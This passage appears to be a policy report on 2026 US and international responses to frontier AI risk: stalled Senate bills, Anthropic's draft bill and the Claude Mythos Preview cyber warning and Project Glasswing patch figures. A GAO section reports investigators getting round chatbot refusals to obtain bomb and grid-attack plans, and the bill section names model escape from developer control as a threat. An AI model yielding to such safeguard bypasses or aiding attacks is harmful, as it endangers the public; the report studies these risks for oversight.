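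The first three and the Thune–Klobuchar proposal had backers from both parties. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pushing for a vote. Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The day before that report, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, had judged the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut".

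One dispute was over whether a federal law should override state laws such as California's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard. Some safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason.

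On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

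The objection came 26 days after the Astra card. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection did not mean that a majority opposed it. Warner could have sought an ordinary vote, but he would have needed Republican leaders' support and time on a crowded calendar.

Cruz was frustrated too. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported the same day that his negotiations with Klobuchar had stalled. He told them any committee work on a bill would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. The House was no closer to acting. Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

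### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was offering to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarised the main provisions. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. An evaluator who found a sufficiently serious danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

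The government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. No other department or agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

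Under the proposal, a named government department would receive a serious finding within 72 hours, so officials would no longer have to spot it in a long system card. But the 72 hours would start only when the evaluator finished the assessment, so a dangerous model could already have been in internal use for some time. The department might then need weeks to persuade a judge.

TechSpot mocked the threshold, which would apparently allow $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. Any numerical limit has that problem. Proving that a model "could" cause $1 billion in damage is probably harder when its developer has concluded only that it cannot rule out a danger. A judge with only the 2025 biology cards as evidence might well have let all three products go ahead.

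Anthropic also had an interest in the details, because the Commerce Department had forced it to switch off two models in June without first going to a judge, and the bill would make that harder. Companies know their own tests best and can usefully suggest how to report them, but legislators have good reason to ask other experts before letting a developer write the conditions for blocking its products. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been advocating the same ideas to federal and state lawmakers since June.

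### Tests by Congress's own investigators

Congress can get evidence from sources other than companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and other matters for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. In a letter dated 17 March, Pfluger (2026) had asked the GAO to review how terrorists might use AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that his request prompted the tests.

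GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reported that all four chatbots had produced feasible plans for attacks. Two gave information on building and detonating a bomb designed to cause mass casualties. The third gave a plan for attacking the electrical grid with a drone, and the fourth gave a plan for attacking it with firearms. The plans included specific targets, locations, times and methods, and each chatbot produced its plan in less than 12 hours.

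The investigators triggered safeguards every time. The chatbots refused requests or removed information, and some accounts faced suspension, but the investigators got round these measures with common tricks. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It concluded that the chatbots had combined existing information in hours rather than weeks or months.

These results differ from most findings in system cards because developers often test models without safeguards, whereas GAO tested what an ordinary customer could get from the products on sale. GAO also had no product to promote. However, it reported only one attack plan per chatbot and did not name the chatbot that produced each plan. One plan per chatbot can show that the safeguards can be broken, but not how often they fail or which company's are best. None of the four plans involved a biological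 weapon, so the tests neither confirm nor refute the warnings of 2025.

GAO also works more slowly than the companies. It dated its report 16 October and released it to the public 33 days later, months after the tests. By then OpenAI had replaced its best model with Astra. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) covered the results on the day of release, when Congress had only a few working weeks left before the new members arrived.

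### Why Congress did not act

One explanation is that the findings never reached most legislators. Garbarino's remark about his colleagues and the senators' letter, which relied on incidents, both support this. On 15 September, 12 days after the Astra card, Republican senators met for their weekly policy lunch. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

The other explanation is that the warnings reached legislators but other considerations outweighed them. Cruz was negotiating his own AI bill, so he is unlikely to have blocked Warner's out of ignorance of the danger. Hawley wanted mandatory testing but was glad that the administration was already doing some informally. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short calendar and other priorities. Irwin listed some of those priorities, including a large budget bill and a war with Iran.

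Johnson and Trump had both heard that AI might be catastrophic, and they publicly rejected the idea. But Johnson was responding to a claim about the end of humanity, which is much easier to dismiss than OpenAI's report that its model had broken into a hardened browser. The general warning had reached him without that specific evidence. If a reporter had asked him about the browser, he would have had to dispute a test result or explain why it didn't matter.

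On balance, lack of information explains the quality of the debate better than its outcome. Legislators in both parties knew enough to write at least seven bills, but they disagreed about state laws, the role of industry and the risk of falling behind China. A clearer system card would not have settled any of those disputes. In July, Warner had introduced another bill, which would have required government tests of the most advanced models before release. He said at the time that many of the country's worst security failures involved dangers that officials had noticed but not acted on until it was too late, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

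### Prospects after the midterms

A month before the elections, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. Until then, the best chance for AI provisions is the annual defence bill, to which members can attach national security measures.

The change may matter more for hearings than for laws. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house, but he can't stop a committee from holding a hearing. Cantwell, an obvious candidate to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, has called for independent testing and strong federal standards. The House Democrats whose requests for hearings failed in September will be able to schedule them and ask executives under oath what their companies' latest tests found.

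## The Claude Mythos Preview warning of April 2026

The Treasury acted on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic published the system card, whereas Congress took months to debate the dangers of new AI models. By then Anthropic had been warning officials privately for at least nine days, and probably for about four weeks. The warning reached the heads of the largest US banks, the vice president and the governor of the Bank of England. It also reached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants defend their networks, but CISA did not get full access to the model until June.

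### The timeline

Some steps are on record, while others rest on anonymous accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By about 10 March | Anthropic warns US officials about the model | Press report at second hand |
| 26 March | Fortune reports a leaked draft announcement | Document; Anthropic confirmed the model |
| 29 March | Axios reports private warnings to top officials | Anonymous sources |
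| About 31 March | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question technology executives | Press report; no participant confirmed it |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs CISA and the Commerce Department | Anthropic's account |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card | Public document |
| 7 April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, warn bank chiefs | On record; guest list anonymous |
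| 10 April | Canadian authorities meet banks | On record |
| Following week | Officials discuss Mythos at the IMF and World Bank meetings | On record |
| 17 April | White House chief of staff Susie Wiles meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | On record; Bessent's presence anonymous |
| 29 April | White House opposes wider access to the model | Anonymous official |
| 21 May | President Trump calls off a planned executive order on AI | On record |
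| June | CISA gets full access | Anonymous sources |

The press learned of the model through what Anthropic called human error. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected other models to follow that would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and said a small group of customers was already trying it, which means they had access at least 12 days before the system card came out.

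The draft contained no test scores, but it described the cyber danger more plainly than the system card's abstract later did. Cybersecurity shares fell the next day on concerns about the model, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*.

On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune wrote on 10 April, citing Axios, that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier. If so, Anthropic was warning officials about two weeks after it gave the model to its own staff.

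Anthropic's public account is less exact. When it launched the model, it mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with US officials about offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. An Anthropic official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that, before any outside release, the company had briefed senior people across the government. These included people at CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CISA declined to comment on Mythos to Axios, so the claim that it was briefed comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing responsible. Nobody in the government seems to have disputed the claim.

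### The Treasury meeting

On 9 April, Bloomberg first reported the bank meeting, citing anonymous sources. The next day a Treasury spokesperson confirmed to PYMNTS that Bessent had convened it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, also confirmed it on Fox News. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended the meeting. Regulators classify all five banks as important to the stability of the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources saw Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrels with Anthropic.

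Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank was probably the best informed because it was the only one among the launch partners of Project Glasswing. Through that programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations the model to find and fix flaws in their software.

American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* placed the meeting at the White House and said Anthropic executives attended. The location is probably wrong, because Hassett said on television that Bessent had brought the bankers "over to the Treasury", and Bloomberg also placed the meeting there. Neither Hassett nor the Treasury mentioned anyone from Anthropic.

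No minutes are public, but Hassett said Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks to make sure the bankers knew about them. TJ Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told American Banker that the meeting also put the warning to the banks on record. He advised them to document their boards' response, because a bank that did nothing after a warning would be in a dangerous legal position. Marlin also recommended independent checks on AI security, a market in which his company may have an interest, but a bank's lawyers could have reached the same conclusion.

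### What prompted the meeting

The meeting and the system card share a date, but the timing of the invitation makes it unlikely that the card led to the meeting. Most of the bankers were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an industry group. One of CNBC's sources said they were having dinner early in the week when the Treasury called them in, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. If that was Monday, the invitation came before the card. If it was Tuesday, Treasury staff would have had only hours to find the cyber finding in the card, explain it to Bessent and bring in Powell.

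Bessent also seems to have been worried already. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Bessent and Vance had held a call with technology executives a week before the launch and asked them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was on the call, so Bessent could have heard about Mythos from him.

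The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell went further in its client memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which described the meeting as "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government. "Undoubtedly" is too strong. The memo's account cites only news reports and Anthropic's publications. Anthropic named CISA and CAISI among the bodies it had briefed, but not the Treasury, and Bessent could also have read about the leaked draft in Fortune.

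Bessent may also have heard from the banks. In *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, Mueller (2026) cited people familiar with the talks who said that financial institutions had warned Bessent about the systems that move money between banks. The most important is the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, which carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all of that if Fedwire failed. Banks had raised such concerns for years, and models like Mythos made the concerns more pressing.

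The dates are therefore good evidence that the system card did not prompt the meeting. They are weaker evidence that the briefings did, because they fit equally well with a call from a worried banker or a press story. Anthropic's private warnings are still the most likely source of the alarm about this model, since few people outside the company knew much about it before 7 April. The Forum's meeting probably explains why Bessent chose that Tuesday.

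### The White House response

Vance seems to have understood the finding well. In May, the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reported that he had told technology executives on a call that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to cope. People familiar with the matter said a White House briefing had helped spark his concern, but did not say who gave it.

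The Journal and CNBC may have described different calls. The Journal dated its call to April, and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* placed it in the week when Bloomberg reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* says they got in on launch day, 7 April, so the Journal's call must have taken place very late that day or afterwards. The guest lists also differ, as only the Journal's includes Elon Musk and only CNBC's includes the heads of the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. There were probably two calls, and only the earlier one, which CNBC described, shows that Vance was concerned before the card came out.

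On 10 April, Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. Hassett may have been describing a private understanding or taking credit for a decision the company had already made.

A week later, Amodei met Wiles at the White House. Sources told Axios that Bessent also attended and that the next steps would concern how departments other than the Pentagon dealt with the model. Both sides told Axios that the talks were productive (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

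The White House then tried to control who else got the model. On 29 April, an unnamed official told the Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. According to The Next Web, the official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service to the government. Anthropic replied in Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter that "compute is not a constraint". On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) called several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the government.

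A formal policy took longer. Hassett suggested in early May that future models might go through a process like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for drugs. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, quickly played this down. Sacks took the cyber danger seriously but thought that reviewing American models missed the point. He said that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months and that the country had to strengthen its systems now.

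There was also a dispute over pace. Bessent thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was leading the response, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) attributes this account to several anonymous officials and others familiar with the matter. On 21 May, 44 days after the Treasury meeting, Trump said he was calling off a widely anticipated order on AI (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). By late June he had issued an order, which Mueller describes as creating a voluntary review process for advanced models and putting the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber information.

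### Who in the government had the model

In April, parts of the US government were using Mythos while others knew it only from briefings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, was using it, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had no access, according to two sources in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The Treasury had warned the banks about the model but didn't seem to have it either, since it was still negotiating for access.

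CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Trump's nominee for permanent director had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. These problems may have made it harder for CISA to assess a new model or negotiate access to it, but Axios could not establish whether they had delayed the agency's access.

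The other obstacle was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but that instruction was on hold during the court case. When agencies asked whether they could use Mythos, the Office of Management and Budget emailed back that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Several people declined to discuss the model with reporters because of the litigation.

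The dispute cannot be the whole explanation, because the NSA belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA could probably get around the dispute more easily because it had the expertise to use the model at once and a strong interest in doing so. MeriTalk reported that in May Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us". Some people in the department evidently believed Anthropic's warning even though their leaders were fighting the company in court.

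CISA's lack of access mattered because water and gas companies, which often have old equipment that is hard to patch, look to it to tell them which threats to deal with first. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, said in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* that meetings with executives achieve little unless officials then work out the policy and ask operators how the threats would play out in practice. The White House relied on agencies such as CISA for that work.

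The warning did reach some of these operators by other routes, but in a poorer form. On 28 April, California's emergency services office published a public bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). It cited Palo Alto Networks as reporting that Anthropic described Mythos as a model "in development" that could pose substantial risk if misused. The agency was still passing on this secondhand account although the system card had come out three weeks earlier and was free to download.

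CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the launch, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. One of them, a US official, said Cairncross's office had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

### Regulators outside the United States

Within three days, on 10 April, Canada's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives met to discuss cybersecurity, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that they discussed Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers.

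The following week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the discussions, according to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, which he said would have to assess the threat quickly. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, expected cyber risk to be essential to the international agenda for months. Katz had been Bessent's chief of staff, so he may have heard about the Treasury's concerns directly.

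Few of the officials could check the claims themselves. British agencies had access to the model through AISI. Most European regulators had been unable to test it, and some told the Financial Times they had not been kept informed. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said she knew of no governance framework for such a model. On 17 April, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission was in talks with Anthropic about its models, including some not yet available in Europe, according to Fortune.

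Anthropic had good reason to limit access, since every additional user made a leak or theft more likely. But its choice of early users left foreign authorities dependent on a private company in another country. A bank supervisor in Paris or Frankfurt could learn from the system card that Mythos could break into browsers, but not whether it could break into their banks' software.

### How far the warning got

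Judged by the five stages from publication to action, the warning went furthest with the large banks.

| Recipient | Noticed | Understood | Believed | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chiefs | By 7 April | Yes | Yes | Yes, several banks tested the model within days |
| CISA | Before 7 April, by Anthropic's account | Unknown | Unknown | No known step until it got access in June |
| White House | By late March or early April | Yes, at least Vance and Bessent | Mostly, with disagreement over the remedy | Yes, but its main order took more than six weeks |
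| European Banking Authority | By mid-April | In outline | Undecided | Had not settled on a response |

Dimon said in mid-April that the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Morgan Stanley and BNY were also working with the model, and Citigroup's finance chief spoke of treating the matter urgently. It is unclear how much of this the Treasury meeting caused. JPMorgan had joined Project Glasswing before the meeting, and the others might have asked Anthropic for access anyway. The meeting included only the largest banks, although Vance had worried about small-town ones.

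At CISA, the warning can be traced only as far as the briefing. Staff there may have understood and believed it, but they could not examine the model and had no instructions to act on. The White House believed the warning enough to hold calls, limit the model's spread and draft an order. Disagreement over what to do and who should be in charge delayed its response.

The European Banking Authority, which helps supervise banks across the European Union, still only partly understood what it faced. Its new head, François-Louis Michaud, said in Washington that "we are now contemplating what is the right answer". He added that the authority had already been hiring cybersecurity specialists, so it could probably respond faster once it understood the threat. A senior banker based in Europe said that the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know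 without access to the model.

### The charge of marketing

Many people suspected that Anthropic was advertising its product by calling it dangerous. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play", according to The Next Web. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model, because by late April it was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion and might sell shares to the public as early as October.

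An administration official made a political version of the charge, telling Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" and using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" during its fight with the Pentagon. The official added that the company was "succeeding".

Anthropic probably benefited in both ways, but the warning could still be true. Schneier himself thought the people panicking about its implications were right. At an event in early May, Amodei and Dimon were asked whether the alarm was justified. Fortune reported that neither answered directly, though Amodei called the risks "very real" and Dimon said cyber had been his bank's biggest risk for years.

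Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* includes outside views partly because its columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected open-weight models to catch up at finding flaws in about six months. Stamos now works for a cybersecurity company, as do many others who commented on Mythos. They may profit from alarm even if they have no link to Anthropic.

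AISI has no product to sell, which makes its assessment more useful. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later described Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. OpenAI's progress also supports Anthropic's forecast that other companies would soon have similar models. The Journal reported that within about a month of the Mythos launch, OpenAI had previewed a cyber model with comparable abilities and restricted access to it.

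### Whether smaller models could do the same

Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, raised a more technical doubt. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave small, cheap open-weight models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the model mattered less than the security expertise built into the system around it, and AISLE sells such a system.

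Critics replied that Fort had made the task much easier by showing the models the relevant code and giving them hints about what was wrong. To find a flaw in a large program, a model must first work out where to look. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another code security company, tested how much such help mattered. When it gave several models the whole file, none correctly identified the flaw. They came closer when they saw only the function containing the flaw, but none found the main problem reliably. They managed that only with a precise description of how the flaw worked.

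AISLE then built a simple scanner that could search an entire codebase without being told where to look. In *System Over Model*, the company reported that the scanner repeatedly detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters (the numbers a model uses for each step of its calculation). The scanner also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These results answer part of the criticism, but the new flaws are the better evidence because AISLE already knew about the showcased flaw when it built the scanner.

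None of this shows that small models matched Mythos. An attacker who finds a flaw must still exploit it, and Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits by itself. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* goes further than the article, which explains that the replications did not cast doubt on the model's overall performance. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, also stressed how detailed the hints in Fort's first tests were.

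Later tests also suggest that open-weight models still trailed Mythos. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model and the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos had clearly surpassed.

If Fort was right that small models could find the same flaws, officials and bank chiefs had less reason to relax, because attackers could already use those models and no company could withhold them. His results weaken Anthropic's claim to have something unique, but they strengthen its advice to patch quickly.

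### The charge that safety rules help the companies that propose them

Critics also argue that leading AI companies warn of danger because the resulting rules would burden their rivals. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, made this argument about open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's paid ones. He noted in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that in July Anthropic was the only leading American developer that still had not signed an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter came from Nvidia, which has its own interests because it sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI.

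In September, after American executives called for slower development, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) similarly concluded that their real motive was "maintaining market dominance". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Chinese companies make many of the open-weight models that such rules might restrict. In November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised the same concern, pointing out that the big American companies were warning of risk while cheaper Chinese models eroded their lead.

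Anthropic also helps fund people who argue for regulation. Brad Carson, who welcomed the White House's turn towards oversight in May, co-leads a political group that has received money from the company, though he may well have held the same views without the money.

Anthropic's warning gave the White House a reason to oppose the company's plans to expand access, and in June the Commerce Department's order led it to switch off two newer models. If Anthropic had hoped that fear of Mythos would bring only convenient rules, it misjudged the government. But it could not have known about these setbacks in March, when it began briefing officials, so they are weak evidence of its motives at that time.

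Anthropic's motives matter more in judging the proposed rules than in judging the cyber finding. CAISI or AISI could check the finding by running Mythos to see whether it broke into a browser, but no such test can show whether limiting open-weight models would do more for public safety or for Anthropic's sales.

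## Whether staged release gives defenders enough time

Anthropic responded to its own warning about Claude Mythos Preview by staging the release. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. A wider release would follow once Anthropic had safeguards it trusted. The plan works only if these defenders can write patches and get users to install them before attackers have a model of similar ability.

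OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It withheld the largest version in February because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, then released increasingly large versions until it published the full model in November. Those nine months gave researchers time to study misuse, but there were no flaws for them to patch.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

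According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which they could use to scan their own code and open-source code. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

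Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

The organisations that joined in the June expansion came from more than 15 countries and extended coverage to power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, so some probably started later than June.

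Such requirements matter because a restricted release gives defenders no head start if attackers get the model too. If the outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day had been criminals planning attacks, they would have had the model almost as early as the defenders.

On 6 October, Anthropic made Glasswing part of a larger scheme with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work. The lowest level covers defensive work and the middle one allows simulated attacks. The top level is for organisations that test the security of power grids, flight operations or transfers between banks, according to 정's report for a Korean news site, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (2026). Glasswing members moved to the top level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants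 for it.

### From flaws found to flaws fixed

After the model flags a suspected flaw in open-source software, Anthropic usually passes it to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. Anthropic sends other reports to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because they have asked for everything it finds.

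Anthropic published its first figures in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May. The newest figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which tracks the open-source flaws its models have found. The May totals for reported and patched flaws come from a separate analysis, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
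|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752* | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587* | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No figure | No figure |

*Only flaws that the model had rated high or critical, the two most serious grades.

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. The number of reports without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is probably smaller. By November, 3,225 of the reports had gone out without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

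Many flaws were also held up before they reached maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Anthropic blames limited capacity. More than 31,000 other suspected flaws were still unchecked. An attacker with a similar model could use a flaw as soon as an attack worked, without writing a report or waiting for a maintainer.

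In May, Anthropic said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported. It explained that most reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. It also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average included only patched flaws, so it left out the slowest cases.

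Companies that control their own code can move faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. According to figures 정 relayed, organisations found more than 129,000 flaws through Glasswing from April to July, 33,000 of them high-risk. Outsiders know least about this work, the largest part of the programme, because these totals don't show how many flaws the partners fixed.

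### The dispute over Anthropic's numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's figures using its public ledger, which lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixed flaws, against 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date.

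Anthropic's two records had also disagreed in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Depending on the record used, maintainers fixed either 208 or 15 more flaws over the next two months. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) covered the November count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

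Garrity also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, which makes the programme look worse than it was, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them according to Anthropic's dashboard, or 4% according to its ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis, also argued that part of VulnCheck's criticism misread the figures. It pointed out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

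Some flaws were less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, had judged. Garrity found that among the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a common tool for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. Curl is only one project, but every false alarm takes time that a maintainer could spend on a real flaw.

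On 8 June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A commenter replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he said was missing.

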